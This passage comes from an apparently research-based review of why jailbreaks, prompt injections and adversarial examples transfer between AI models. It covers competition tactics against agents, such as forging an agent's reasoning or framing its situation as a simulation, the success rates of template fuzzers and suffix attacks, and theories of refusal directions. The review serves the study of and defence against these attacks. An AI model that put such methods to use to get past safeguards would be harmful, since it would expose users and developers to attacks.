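In all six pairs of models, attacks transferred better from the more robust model to the less robust one. The average transfer rate was 72% in that direction and 20% in the other. The pattern follows robustness rather than size, since attacks from the 70-billion-parameter Llama model rarely worked on the much smaller gpt-oss 20B.

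But the columns don't support the stronger claim. Attacks from gpt-oss 120B, the most robust source, were the least successful of the three sets on both Qwen and Llama. They did best only on gpt-oss 20B, a smaller model from the same family. In this experiment, the target's weakness and its relationship to the source model explain more of the attacks' success than the source's robustness does.

The researchers also replayed 40 attacks from gpt-oss 120B on newer commercial models. By the same standard, the success rate was 70% on both GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash, 17.5% on Claude Opus 4.7 and 15% on Claude Sonnet 4.6. The researchers had chosen these attacks because they scored the full 5 points on gpt-oss 120B. If success on the newer models also requires 5 points, the rates fall to 17.5% on GPT-5, 22.5% on Gemini, 7.5% on Opus and 5% on Sonnet. gpt-oss 120B was also the judge, so its errors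 could inflate all of these rates.

A smaller experiment gives some support to the claim about robust sources. In *Give a Positive Review Only*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025) hid instructions in 100 scientific papers and asked language models to rate the papers from 1 to 10. One fixed injection raised DeepSeek's average rating from 7.1 to 9.9, but GPT-5's only from 5.7 to 5.9. The researchers then used a language model to revise the injection for up to three rounds against each reviewing model, and tested the best injection for each model on the others.

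GPT-5 gave an average rating of 7.96 with the injection revised against GPT-5 itself, 6.77 with the one revised against Gemini 2.5 Pro and 5.88 with the one revised against DeepSeek. Relative to the fixed injection's 5.93, the Gemini version retained about 40% of the possible gain and the DeepSeek version retained none. DeepSeek had rated papers with the original injection so highly that the search usually stopped after about one round. Attacks from robust models may transfer better partly because an attacker has little reason to improve an attack on an easily fooled model. These results cover only three models and one injection per source.

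Published jailbreak methods are harder to compare because most studies use different models and judges. In *SoK*, a systematisation of jailbreak research, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested 13 methods under the same conditions. They built prompts on four source models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3, and tried them on three open models with 3 to 27 billion parameters. The table shows six of the methods.

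| Method | What it does | Average transferred ASR | Average transfer ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM-Adaptive | alters both wording and individual tokens | 43.4% | 0.46 |
| PAP | phrases the request persuasively | 35.8% | 0.90 |
| ReNeLLM | places the request inside a harmless-looking task | 32.3% | 0.43 |
| PAIR | uses a language model to revise the prompt | 28.4% | 1.34 |
| DrAttack | splits the request into parts | 11.4% | 2.62 |
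| CipherChat | puts the request in code | 3.7% | 0.14 |

The method with the highest rate also optimises tokens, so it isn't purely a plain-language attack. PAP, which uses ordinary language, came second at about 36%. These rates include prompts that had failed on their source model, whereas both Gray Swan experiments started from attacks that had worked on at least one model. The 43% here is therefore not comparable with the 44% to 81% for Opus attacks.

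The transfer ratio is the success rate on the target divided by the success rate on the source, so it differs from retention. Three of the 13 methods had an average ratio above 1, meaning they did better on the targets. Xu and colleagues suggest that this happens when the source model is safer than the target, and that a prompt that fails on a well-defended model can still break a weaker one.

This fits the general pattern, but the ratios can be misleading. DrAttack succeeded on only 2.5% of requests to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so a 10% success rate on a target would give a ratio of 4. That could greatly raise DrAttack's average ratio even if the attack were weak on every model. The published averages also combine all four sources, so they can't show whether prompts from Claude worked better than prompts from a less robust model on the same target.

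Attacks therefore transfer from robust models to weak ones in every study that reports results for each pair of models. The evidence that developing an attack on a robust model improves it is more mixed. Both competitions and the paper-review experiment support this, but the automated search mostly does not.

### Transfer across tasks

A tactic may also carry over from one task to another. Dziemian and colleagues used language models to sort the competition's attempts into 27 tactics, with about four tactics per attempt. Forging the agent's own reasoning had the highest overall success rate, at 4.3%, compared with 3.2% for all attempts. All but three tactics had success rates between 3.0% and 4.3%. An attacker's tactic is therefore a weak predictor of whether the attack will work, although overlap between tactics may hide some differences.

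The most successful tactics also depended on the task. The organisers listed the top three for each of tool use, coding and computer use, and only one tactic, hiding a harmful command among harmless ones, appeared on more than one list. This is understandable, since an attacker who wants a coding agent to run a command faces a different problem from one who wants an assistant to delete an appointment.

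Some specific templates still worked across many tasks. The organisers converted the text of each successful attack into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, linked attacks with very similar lists, and found five groups that each covered at least three scenarios. The largest group contained 63 nearly identical attacks that presented the agent's situation as a simulation with its own controls. These attacks succeeded in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on 9 models.

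The 63 attacks cover at most a third of the 189 possible combinations of nine models and 21 tasks, so they don't show that the template works on every model in every task. The grouping also leaves out failed attempts, so it gives no success rate. One participant wrote all 63 attacks and could adjust the template for each scenario, which makes this adapted transfer. Each of the next three groups also came from a single participant. The organisers caution that participants may have arrived at similar templates because they already knew the same techniques, so a template's popularity partly reflects what attackers have learned from one another.

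The 2025 competition offers a better measure because its results show how often one template succeeded. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* describes a template with a slot for any harmful request. Sent as a single message, the template caused violations in 58% of the tested scenarios on Gemini 1.5 Flash, 50% on Gemini 2.0 Flash, 45% on Gemini 1.5 Pro, and 33% on both Command-R and Llama 3.3 70B. These models were among the easier targets, and the researchers found that most of the successful attacks were closely tailored to one scenario and one model. The automatic judging was also imperfect. In one scenario where the agent was supposed to avoid French, a participant passed the check by getting the agent to repeat a single French word that resembles an English one.

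## Why an input that breaks one model can break another

Plain-language attacks may transfer because all chatbots follow instructions, but this does not explain why a string of gibberish, or a nearly invisible change to a picture, sometimes works on a model the attacker had no access to. Researchers have proposed three main explanations. Models may learn the same brittle patterns from their training data. They may represent inputs in similar ways, so that an input that confuses one also confuses another. Or transfer may depend on whether the attacker changes the input or the model's internal representation of it, because two models can give identical answers while storing information in unrelated forms.

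### Brittle patterns in the data

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argued that adversarial images exploit patterns that really do help with classification. They define a *feature* as any function *f* that assigns a number to an input, such as a score for how furry a picture looks. With two classes, labelled *y* = +1 and *y* = −1, a feature is useful if it tends to agree with the label:

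average of *y* × *f*(*x*) ≥ ρ, for some ρ > 0

It is also robust if it still tends to agree after an attacker has made the most damaging change δ within a permitted size:

average of the lowest value of *y* × *f*(*x* + δ) ≥ γ, for some γ > 0

A *non-robust feature* is a pattern that helps a classifier predict the right label but that a small change to the input can reverse. Training rewards a classifier only for accuracy, so it will learn to use a faint pixel pattern that predicts "cat" just as it learns to use ears and a tail. An attacker can reverse that faint pattern without visibly changing the picture. Two classifiers trained on similar pictures probably rely on some of the same patterns, in which case the same change would make both misclassify the picture.

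Ilyas and colleagues tested whether such patterns exist by altering each training picture slightly so that an ordinary classifier assigned it to a different class, then relabelling it with that class. To a person, the new set looked mislabelled, with dogs marked as cats. They trained new classifiers on these pictures alone and tested them on normal pictures with correct labels. If the alterations had been meaningless noise, the new classifiers would not have learned to recognize real cats.

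| Training data | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on a reduced ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original pictures and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered pictures, new class chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered pictures, new class determined by the old one | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would score 10% on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes. The bottom row is the most convincing result despite having the lowest accuracy. With random classes, a little information from the visible features can leak into the new labels. But if every dog is labeled "cat", the visible features point to the wrong answer, and a classifier that relied on them would do worse than guessing. The 43.7% must therefore come from non-robust features.

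Ilyas and colleagues connected this to transfer by training five architectures on the altered pictures, which they had made with a ResNet-50. The architectures that learned most from these pictures were also fooled most often by ResNet-50's adversarial examples. Their explanation predicts this pattern, but five architectures are a small sample, and some other resemblance to ResNet-50 could also produce it.

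Not every adversarial example works this way. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that Preetum Nakkiran constructed some that did not transfer, and that a classifier trained on them could not learn to label normal pictures. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) also separates examples that use features of the data from examples that exploit sharp bends in one model's loss. It distinguishes them by how well they transfer to copies of the model with different starting weights. This may be useful for sorting attacks, but it makes transfer part of the definition, so the categories can't explain why an attack transfers.

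Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) objected in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* that a truly useful feature should help with more than one kind of training. They made a version of CIFAR-10 that contained only non-robust features and trained networks on it in four ways: learning from labels, matching altered copies of the same picture, filling in hidden patches, and removing noise. They then measured how accurately a simple classifier could label pictures using what each network had learned, as a fraction of its accuracy after the same kind of training on normal pictures.

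In the worst of the four cases, non-robust features retained 30.7% of normal accuracy, compared with 79.1% for robust features. Adversarial images followed the same pattern, transferring well between architectures trained on labels but poorly between training methods, even when the architecture was the same.

The objection narrows the original explanation but does not refute it, because networks that learn in the same way may still share brittle patterns. Most language models first learn to predict the next token, so attacks could transfer between them.

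### Why slightly robust sources work better

Even classifiers that learn from labels seem to share fewer features than the original explanation suggests. In *A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way*, Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021) altered 1,000 pictures so that a ResNet-50 assigned each to a randomly chosen wrong class. They repeated this with versions of ResNet-50 given different amounts of *adversarial training*, which is training on altered pictures. The table shows how often other networks also chose the intended wrong class.

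| Target network | Ordinary source | Slightly robust source | More robust source |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121 | 77.9% | 84.0% | 67.0% |
| VGG16 | 40.0% | 78.8% | 62.4% |
| ResNet-50 v2 | 15.3% | 64.5% | 59.5% |
| ViT | 3.9% | 33.4% | 36.0% |
| CLIP | 0.4% | 11.2% | 26.7% |

Making the source slightly robust improved transfer to every target, including ViT and CLIP, whose architecture is very different from ResNet's. Springer and colleagues then altered pictures so that the source network represented each one internally like a different picture, and checked whether the target networks did the same. With an ordinary source, they mostly did not. The researchers concluded that ordinary networks share only a few features, perhaps especially vulnerable ones, while a slightly robust network shares features with all of them. This may help explain why early attacks on image classifiers could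 make a new network give a wrong answer much more easily than they could make it give a particular wrong answer. Making the source very robust reduced transfer, probably because the source then did not use brittle features that the targets still used.

In a companion paper, *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021), Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon argued that many non-robust features respond to small parts of patterns that people can see, such as a cat's whiskers. They trained classifiers on relabelled pictures in which the visible features pointed to the wrong class, then tested them on pictures with only robust features. If robust and non-robust features were unrelated, accuracy should have been no better than chance. It was about 22% to 24% on a nine-class version of ImageNet, twice the chance rate, but only 11% to 14% on CIFAR-10, where chance is 10%. A robust source may produce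 better attacks because fooling it requires changing a whole visible pattern, which also changes the smaller parts that other networks rely on.

The classifier results resemble those from the Gray Swan competitions, where attacks that had worked on robust models transferred best. They make the competition finding more plausible but don't explain it, because resisting small pixel changes is very different from refusing harmful requests.

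### Two training runs on the same text

If shared data were the main reason that jailbreaks transfer, two language models trained on the same text should have nearly the same weaknesses. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 150 models with 1 billion parameters each. The researchers started with 75 base models, three for each of 25 text collections. The three differed only in their random seed, which determined the starting weights and the order of the text. They then gave two copies of each base model the same safety training, changing only the order of the examples.

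They collected 20 responses from every model to each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts and recorded how often the model failed to refuse. For each pair of models, they calculated how closely these rates matched from prompt to prompt, correcting for random variation in sampling. They also took the tenth of prompts that most often broke one model and compared both models' failure rates on them.

| What the two models share | Correlation across prompts | Second model's failure rate relative to the first |
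|---|---|---|
| Text and training run | 0.984 | 0.994 |
| Text only | 0.811 | 0.931 |
| Neither | 0.779 | 0.919 |

A new training run lowered the correlation by 0.173, and changing the text as well lowered it by only another 0.032. The seed also seems to matter little. When Chang and colleagues repeated one run from its original seed on their own hardware, the new models matched the original only slightly better than models from a different seed did. Tiny differences in computation during training were apparently enough to change which jailbreaks worked.

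This is strong evidence that the choice of text does not determine a model's particular weaknesses. It is weaker evidence against the idea that shared data causes transfer, because the collections could differ only in how their creators filtered or mixed the text. All 150 models also had the same basic design and safety training, so the correlation of 0.779 between models with different text could still come from things they had in common. The choice of text affected how often a model broke more than it affected which prompts broke it. It accounted for about half of the variation between models in average failure rate, though this estimate has a wide margin of error.

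The most effective prompts lost only 7% of their effect when the training run changed. Much of what the models shared came from two general effects: some jailbreak templates are stronger than others, and some requests are easier to get answered. Chang and colleagues removed both effects from a subset of 1,212 prompts built from 91 templates. The advantage of sharing a training run, measured as a difference in correlation, then rose from 0.210 to 0.525. Which template works on which request seems to depend heavily on the individual training run.

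This matters to someone who picks an attack by testing it on one model. The same template out of 91 was the best on both models in 67% of pairs that differed only in the order of safety training, but in only 27% of pairs from different pretraining runs. The models are small, and the main measure counts any coherent response that isn't a refusal, even if it wouldn't help someone do harm. The drop in correlation was similar when the researchers used different safety data, and somewhat smaller when two of them labelled 1,200 responses by hand.

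### Similar internal representations

Each layer of a language model turns the text it has read into lists of numbers called *activations*. Two prompts with similar activations in one model can also have similar activations in another model with different weights. Angell and colleagues tested whether this kind of similarity between models predicts transfer, using the 20 models and 10,329 adversarial inputs described earlier. They used an input's strength on the source model (its average score, from 0 to 1, over ten responses) to predict its success on the target (its best score). Strength is the better measure of how reliably an attack works on its source, because an input that gets one response scored 0.9 and nine scored 0 has a strength of only 0.09 but a success score of 0.9.

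To compare two models, the researchers gave both the same 10,000 harmless prompts and recorded the representation of each prompt about four-fifths of the way through the network. In each model, they linked every prompt to the 100 prompts with the closest representations. The *mutual nearest-neighbour* measure is then:

similarity = links found in both models / links found in at least one model

Suppose there are four prompts, about baking bread, baking a cake, getting a loan for a bakery, and getting a mortgage, and each links to its nearest neighbour. In model A, bread and cake link to each other, as do the loan and the mortgage. Model B has the same links, except that the bakery loan links to bread instead of the mortgage. The models share three links out of five different links in total, so their similarity is 3/5, or 0.6. Rotating or rescaling all of a model's representations doesn't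 change the similarity, because it depends only on which prompts are nearest neighbours.

For each pair of models, Angell and colleagues calculated how well an input's strength on one model (the source) predicted its success on the other (the target). Their score is the chance that a randomly chosen input that succeeds on the target is stronger on the source than a randomly chosen input that fails on the target. A score of 0.5 would mean that strength on the source does not help predict success on the target. None of the 380 pairs had both high similarity and a low score, although some dissimilar pairs also had high scores. Similarity and score were more closely related among models with at least 14 billion parameters.

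The 380 pairs give only 190 distinct results, because the researchers averaged the two directions of transfer, and all of these results come from the same 20 models. The score also measures whether the attacks that are stronger against one model are stronger against the other, so it can be high even if one of them rarely breaks.

Similar models often share a developer, training data or safety methods, any of which could cause both the similarity and the transfer. Angell and colleagues therefore changed the similarity directly. In three pairs of models from different families, they trained one model to imitate the other's answers to harmless requests, without showing it any of the other's answers to harmful ones. In each pair, the two models' representations became more alike, and both existing jailbreaks and new ones optimised on the imitator transferred better from the imitator to the model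 it had imitated.

This experiment is causal evidence that making the source model more like the target increases transfer. The target stayed the same throughout, so it could not have become easier to attack, and the source model before training served as the comparison. The result also supports the earlier suggestion that suffixes from Vicuna worked well on GPT-3.5 because Vicuna had been trained on ChatGPT's responses. But the experiment does not establish which kind of similarity matters. Imitation changes much more than which prompts are neighbours, and similarity rose quickly and then levelled off, while transfer did not follow the same curve.

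Wertheizer and colleagues found that greater similarity between models went with better transfer only within a model family. Within families, the rank correlation between how similar two models' representations were and how well suffix attacks transferred between them was +0.91. Across families it was −0.34, so attacks transferred somewhat less well between more similar models. Three other measures of similarity also correlated positively with transfer within families and negatively across them. Angell and colleagues' models came from three families, so their overall trend could partly reflect transfer between models in the same family. An attacker choosing an open model to stand in for an unrelated commercial one can't safely assume that the most similar model is the best choice.

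### The refusal direction

Models might differ in most respects and still share a weakness in how they recognise harmful requests. Andy Arditi and colleagues had found that subtracting a model's average activation on harmless prompts from its average on harmful ones gives a *refusal direction*. Adding this direction to the model's activations makes it refuse harmless requests, and removing it makes refusals of harmful requests less likely. Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, measured how far a suffix moves a request away from refusal:

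push = alignment with the refusal direction without the suffix − alignment with the suffix

They generated 100 suffixes for each of 100 harmful requests on each of four open models, then tried every suffix on the other 99 requests. In all four models, suffixes with a larger push were more likely to work on new requests. Similarity in meaning between the original request and the new one explained less than 5% of the variation in success. Movement in other directions also affected success, but its effect was usually smaller and varied between models.

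Most of these results concern transfer between requests on a single model. Ball and colleagues studied transfer between models only for Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5. For suffixes from Llama, an increase of one standard deviation in push multiplied the odds of success on Qwen by about 3.8, with the other factors at their averages. Too few suffixes from Qwen worked on Llama for a useful analysis. Llama was the more robust model, so this is the same asymmetry seen in the plain-language attacks.

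The researchers also changed the suffix search to favour a larger push. At the best setting, the share of request-suffix combinations that worked on Llama 3.2 rose from 1.4% to 2.1%. This supports a causal role for the push, although the improvement is small in absolute terms and the test covered only one model.

Wertheizer and colleagues tried the opposite intervention. Their defence, AnchorRep, trains a model to move its representations of harmful prompts away from another model's. It cut the success rate of their 2,000 transferred suffix attacks on Mistral from 36% to 1.1%, and the rate was 1.1% or lower on the four other models they defended.

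The defence clearly stopped these attacks, but probably not just because it made the models less alike. Its training also moves harmful prompts towards the refusal direction and tries to preserve normal answers to harmless ones. When the researchers removed the part that separates the two models' representations, transferred attacks on Mistral still failed every time, even though the similarity between the models on harmful prompts was 0.58, about twice the 0.28 under the full defence. However, without that part, Mistral's refusal rate on a test set of harmless requests rose by 32 percentage points, compared with 4 points under the full defence.

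Separating the representations therefore seems to have helped keep Mistral useful, while the rest of the training was enough to stop transfer. AnchorRep also reduced the success of attacks optimised directly on the defended models in 21 of 25 combinations of attack and model, which suggests that it improves robustness more generally.

Defences can transfer too. *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (2026), which compares models by their behaviour, reports that optimising prompt-based defences for a few representative models gave most of the benefit of optimising them separately for every model.

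### Attacks on inputs and attacks on representations

Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) proposed in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* that whether an attack transfers depends on what the attacker changes. They wanted to explain why image jailbreaks had not transferred when other attacks had. An attack on the input, which they call a data-space attack, can transfer because different models receive the same input. An attack on a model's internal representation usually can't, because another model may represent the same information differently.

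They demonstrated this with a simple network that turns an input *x* into a representation φ(*x*), a list of *H* numbers, and then combines those numbers using a list of weights *w*:

*f*(*x*) = *w* · φ(*x*)

The dot means that matching entries are multiplied and the results added. Now take any invertible matrix *Q*, which can rotate or stretch the representation, and use it to build a second network:

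φ′(*x*) = *Q*⁻¹φ(*x*) and *w*′ = *Q*ᵀ*w*

The two changes cancel out:

*f*′(*x*) = (*Q*ᵀ*w*) · (*Q*⁻¹φ(*x*)) = *w* · (*QQ*⁻¹φ(*x*)) = *w* · φ(*x*) = *f*(*x*)

The networks give the same output for every possible input, including any input an attacker has altered. Attacks on the input therefore transfer perfectly.

Suppose the attacker instead adds a list of numbers *d* directly to the representation. The first network's output changes by *w* · *d* and the second's by *w* · (*Qd*), which is generally a different amount. For example, take two-number representations with *w* = (1, 0) and *Q* a quarter turn. Adding *d* = (1, 0) changes the first network's output by 1, but it doesn't change the second network's output because *Qd* = (0, 1).

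The expected loss is easy to calculate if *Q* is a random rotation. The most damaging change of a given size points in the same direction as *w*. The share of its effect that carries over is:

*R* = *w* · (*Qw*) / (*w* · *w*) = cos θ

where θ is the angle between *w* and its rotated copy. *R* then behaves like one coordinate of a randomly chosen point on a sphere of radius 1 in *H* dimensions. The squares of all *H* coordinates add up to 1, so the average value of *R*² is 1/*H*. *R* is equally likely to be positive or negative, and its average absolute size is:

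average |*R*| ≈ √(2 / (π*H*))

For *H* = 4,096, a common size in language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, this is about 1.2%. Half the time, the effect moves the second network's output in the wrong direction for the attacker. The probability that the carried-over effect is at least 10% in either direction is below three in a billion.

Gupta and colleagues then tested the idea on real networks by training ten image classifiers that differed only in their random seed. Changes to the pixels worked nearly as well on new classifiers as on the ones originally attacked, but changes to internal layers mostly failed to transfer. Changes to the first layer sometimes transferred, perhaps because the networks had not diverged much by that layer.

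The experiments on language models used *soft prompts*, lists of numbers that enter the model directly in place of tokens. Soft prompts optimised on one model almost never worked on independently developed models, but they often worked across 13 versions of a Llama model with 3 billion parameters (the original and checkpoints from three further training runs). The average cosine similarity between these versions' representations was above 0.9, where 1 means that two representations point in the same direction. For independently developed models, it was below 0.05.

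This fits Chang and colleagues' finding that models from the same pretraining run have nearly identical weaknesses. Further training seems to leave most of the original representation in place, so an attack that depends on the exact form of that representation can still work.

### Do image jailbreaks fit the theory?

Applying the theory to image jailbreaks takes an extra step because pixels are part of the input. If two vision-language models computed exactly the same function, an altered picture would affect both equally. The failures to transfer therefore imply that the models respond differently to altered pictures, even though they may respond similarly to normal ones.

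Gupta and colleagues attribute this to the *projector*, which converts the image-processing network's output into a form the language model can use. They found that different models' representations of the same picture were dissimilar immediately after the projector. When they bypassed the projector and optimised an attack directly on the representation at that point, the attack did transfer to other models. This could explain why sharing an image-processing component or a language model had not helped in the earlier experiments, since the models could still have different projectors. A picture affects the language model rather like a direct change to its representations.

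That account is plausible for models with a separate projector, but Gupta and colleagues did not test models that process images and text together from the start. *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that image jailbreaks can transfer when the search is constrained, while an unconstrained search overfits to its source model. Some of the earlier failures to transfer may therefore have come from how researchers searched for attacks, as well as from differences between the models.

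The mathematical example is also far simpler than a real network. Separately trained models differ by more than a rotation and don't compute exactly the same function, so even attacks on the input transfer imperfectly. The correlation of 0.811 between Chang and colleagues' separate training runs gives some idea of how imperfect the transfer is. The soft-prompt results are less certain than the classifier results because the attacks varied greatly in strength between runs, even on their source models.

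Gupta and colleagues suggest that attacks on representations might transfer more often if larger models converge on similar representations. But some of the evidence for convergence uses the nearest-neighbour measure, which ignores rotation, so a high score does not guarantee that attacks will transfer. In their own results, some independently developed language models scored as high as 0.99 on another similarity measure that ignores rotation, but their representations pointed in almost unrelated directions, and soft prompts almost never transferred between such models.

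## Search procedures: fuzzing, stress testing and attack algorithms

An attack that depends on one model's internal representation rarely works on another, but a tester can rerun the search that found it on the other model. Does a search procedure that finds more failures than others on the source also find more on the target with the same amount of searching?

### The fuzzing loop

Most fuzzers for ordinary software repeat the same few steps:

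1. The tester supplies some sample inputs, called *seeds*. For an image viewer, these might be ordinary picture files.
2. The fuzzer selects an input from its collection and *mutates* it, for example by changing or deleting some bytes.
3. It runs the program on the mutated input and records any crash, along with the parts of the code that the program executed.
4. If the program executed code that no earlier input had reached, the fuzzer adds the new input to its collection and may mutate it again later.

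*Coverage* is the amount of code reached so far. Testers often measure it by counting edges, which are jumps between blocks of code. Crashes are rare, so a fuzzer that kept only crashing inputs would have almost no inputs to build on. Coverage lets it measure progress long before it finds a crash.

Fuzzing clearly works on many programs, since Google's OSS-Fuzz project has used it to find thousands of bugs in open-source software. But the best fuzzer for one program may not be the best for another. In *Revisiting Neural Program Smoothing for Fuzzing*, Nicolae, Eisele and Zeller (2023) ran six fuzzers on 23 programs for 24 hours each and repeated every run 30 times. AFL++, the successor to the popular fuzzer AFL, reached the most code on ten programs, and another descendant of AFL did so on eight.

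Wolff, Böhme and Roychoudhury (2022), in *Explainable Fuzzer Evaluation*, describe a similar pattern in a comparison of 11 fuzzers on 23 programs. Most had nearly the same average rank, although individual programs often had a clear winner. In *SBFT Tool Competition 2023* (2023), one fuzzer did consistently well, but the choice of fuzzer mattered far more on some programs than on others. Scores ranged from 22 to 95 on a program that draws fonts, while every fuzzer came within about 2% of the best on one that decodes pictures.

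Even on a single program, the ranking of fuzzers can depend on the seeds. Wolff and colleagues tested four fuzzers on a colour-management program. AFL++ came first and LibFuzzer last when the seeds came from earlier LibFuzzer runs, but a version of LibFuzzer came first and AFL last when the seeds came from AFL. This change of seeds cut the chance that a random AFL run would beat a random LibFuzzer run from 85% to less than 1%. A likely reason is that a fuzzer gains little from seeds that already contain most of what it would have found.

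Developers can also tune a fuzzer to the programs they test it on. Wolff and colleagues note that AFL++ had gone through more than 100 experiments on one public benchmark in two years, raising concerns about overfitting. Zou and colleagues saw a similar problem in suffixes optimised for too long on their source models.

### Fuzzers that learn where to mutate

Neuzz, a fuzzer from 2018, replaces some random mutations with ones guided by a small neural network. It trains the network to predict which control-flow edges an input will reach, then uses the network's gradients to choose which bytes to change, an idea that comes from adversarial images. Neuzz trains a new network for every program, so only the advantage of using one has to transfer.

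Nicolae and colleagues found that plain AFL reached more code than Neuzz on 20 of the 23 programs, and more than a later fuzzer of the same kind on 18. They also examined the networks in Neuzz++, their own improved version. On a program that reads PNG pictures, the network predicted almost the same coverage for every input. Its training data included only edges that some input had already reached, so it could not be used to target new ones.

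The developers of Neuzz rejected these results in *When Revisiting is Wrong! Rebuttal* (She, Pei and colleagues, 2024). They report that Nicolae and colleagues had run Neuzz in a slow mode and its rivals in a fast one, and that a bug had stopped Neuzz early. They also object that the training inputs varied too much and that the results left out some of the inputs Neuzz had found. After correcting these errors, they ran Neuzz and AFL five times each on four programs. Neuzz reached 2% to 34% more code than AFL on each program. In the earlier study, AFL had beaten Neuzz on at least two of these programs, bloaty and curl.

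It is therefore unclear whether Neuzz's advantage over AFL carries over to new programs. The rebuttal covers only four programs and does not compare Neuzz with AFL++, the strongest fuzzer in the earlier study. It also doesn't retest Neuzz++, which, on 16 of the 23 programs, found less than 0.5% additional edges beyond those AFL++ reached. According to She and colleagues, Neuzz needs training inputs of similar length that differ by only a few bytes, so a tester who uses it on a new program needs to know how to prepare them.

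*MTFuzz* (2020) tests whether the network itself can transfer between programs that read the same type of file. The researchers fuzzed one program for an hour, then ran the resulting inputs on another. For example, inputs found by fuzzing the program nm reached 2,575 new edges in readelf with no further fuzzing. When the researchers also transferred part of the network and continued fuzzing on readelf, the total rose to 3,329. Fuzzing readelf from the start reached 5,153.

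Measured by new edges instead of successful attacks, retention across the eight pairs of programs was 17% to 50% with the old inputs alone (fixed transfer) and 28% to 65% with the network and further fuzzing (adapted transfer). The network seems to learn something about the file format that is useful in other programs. Transferred runs beat AFL on every target, but they all reached less code than MTFuzz did when it started on the target, so transfer would be worthwhile only if it saved time. Nicolae and colleagues left MTFuzz out of their comparison because it was too cumbersome to set up, so they provide no independent check.

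### When the signal of progress does not transfer

Fuzzing an image classifier requires a different signal, because a classifier runs nearly the same code on every picture. *DeepXplore* (2017) proposes *neuron coverage*:

neuron coverage = neurons that at least one test input activates / all neurons tested

*A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) describes DeepXplore, which searches for inputs on which several networks disagree. Disagreement indicates a probable failure, since the networks can't all be right. DeepXplore also tries to activate neurons that earlier inputs had not, where activating a neuron means raising its output above a chosen threshold. The search's progress is measured by neuron coverage, the share of neurons activated so far.

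Neuron coverage is only loosely analogous to code coverage. A branch in a program often handles a distinct case, such as a damaged file, but a single neuron need not correspond to anything so specific. Coverage also can't guide the search once it reaches its maximum, even if failures remain. *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (2019) cites experiments in which 25 random inputs activated nearly all of a network's neurons, and it reports finding more failures after coverage had reached 100%.

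Coverage figures are not comparable across networks. In *DeepXplore*, the same 10,000 pictures of handwritten digits activated 57.7% of the neurons in one network, 76.4% in another and 83.6% in a third.

Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues tested neuron coverage in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (2020) and found that it tracked failures poorly, and that increasing it could produce tests that found fewer defects. The fuzzing loop can therefore keep raising coverage on a neural network without getting better at finding failures. In ordinary software, by contrast, fuzzers that reach more code tend to find more bugs. Researchers have proposed more detailed coverage measures for neural networks, but these are also disputed, as the critical review *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* (2026) shows.

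### Template fuzzers for language models

*GPTFUZZER* (Yu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) adapted the fuzzing loop to jailbreaks. Its seeds were 77 human-written templates. ChatGPT mutated them by rewriting, combining, lengthening or shortening them, and a small classifier labelled the target's answers. The fuzzer kept a template if it drew at least one harmful answer. This signal measures failure directly, which avoids the main problem with neuron coverage. But when the fuzzer tests templates on only one question, a template that nearly works scores the same as one that fails completely.

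Yu and colleagues reran this search on Llama 2 7B, which was much harder to attack than ChatGPT at the time. The best human-written template succeeded on 99% of 100 questions with ChatGPT but only 20% with Llama 2. All 77 templates had failed on 46 of the questions with Llama 2, and the researchers allowed the fuzzer up to 500 queries for each of these.

| Seeds | Questions broken, out of 46 | Average queries |
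|---|---|---|
| All 77 templates | 43 | 178 |
| The five that had worked best on Llama 2 | 46 | 22 |
| Only those that had never worked on Llama 2 | 21 | 359 |

None of the templates in the last row had worked on any question on Llama 2, yet mutated versions of them succeeded on nearly half of the hardest questions. Using only the five best templates made the search about eight times faster than using all 77, but the average of 22 queries excludes the 7,700 that the researchers had already sent to Llama 2 to identify those five. No baseline gives the bare questions 500 tries each, so some of the successes could come from repeated attempts alone.

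Yu and colleagues also tested whether templates transfer to new models without changes. They ran the fuzzer on ChatGPT, Llama 2 7B and Vicuna-7B together, keeping only templates that worked on all three. They then tried the best five on nine other models with 100 new questions, counting a question as a success if any of the five worked. The attack success rate was about 95% on PaLM 2, 90% on Claude 2, 80% on Llama 2 70B and just over 60% on Bard and GPT-4.

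These rates are far higher than the 2.1% that Zou and colleagues reported for suffixes on Claude 2, although the questions and judges were different. The models also date from 2023, and the human-written templates already worked well on several of them. In a validation test, the classifier wrongly marked 2.7% of harmless answers as harmful. At that error rate, five independent tries per question would produce a false success on about 13% of questions, which could noticeably inflate the lower rates but can't explain the higher ones. Retention is unknown because the researchers did not run the fuzzer directly on any of the nine models.

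AutoDAN-Turbo, a 2024 system, builds a strategy library by recording descriptions of tactics that have worked, and uses this library to guide later attacks. Such a library is more general than a template, and using it on a new target is a form of adapted transfer.

### From a cheap simulator to a costly one

Developers of self-driving cars have a similar problem, because their most realistic simulators are too slow for an exhaustive search. In *adaptive stress testing*, a program learns by reinforcement learning to control the car's surroundings, such as a pedestrian's movements and the noise in the car's sensors. It tries to cause a collision through the most probable sequence of disturbances *d*₁ to *d*ₙ. A run that ends in a collision scores

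score = log P(*d*₁) + log P(*d*₂) + … + log P(*d*ₙ)

and a run without a collision gets a prohibitive penalty. Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, so the highest score belongs to the most likely failure. Without this term, the program might find only absurd collisions, such as one where the pedestrian sprints back and forth in front of the car.

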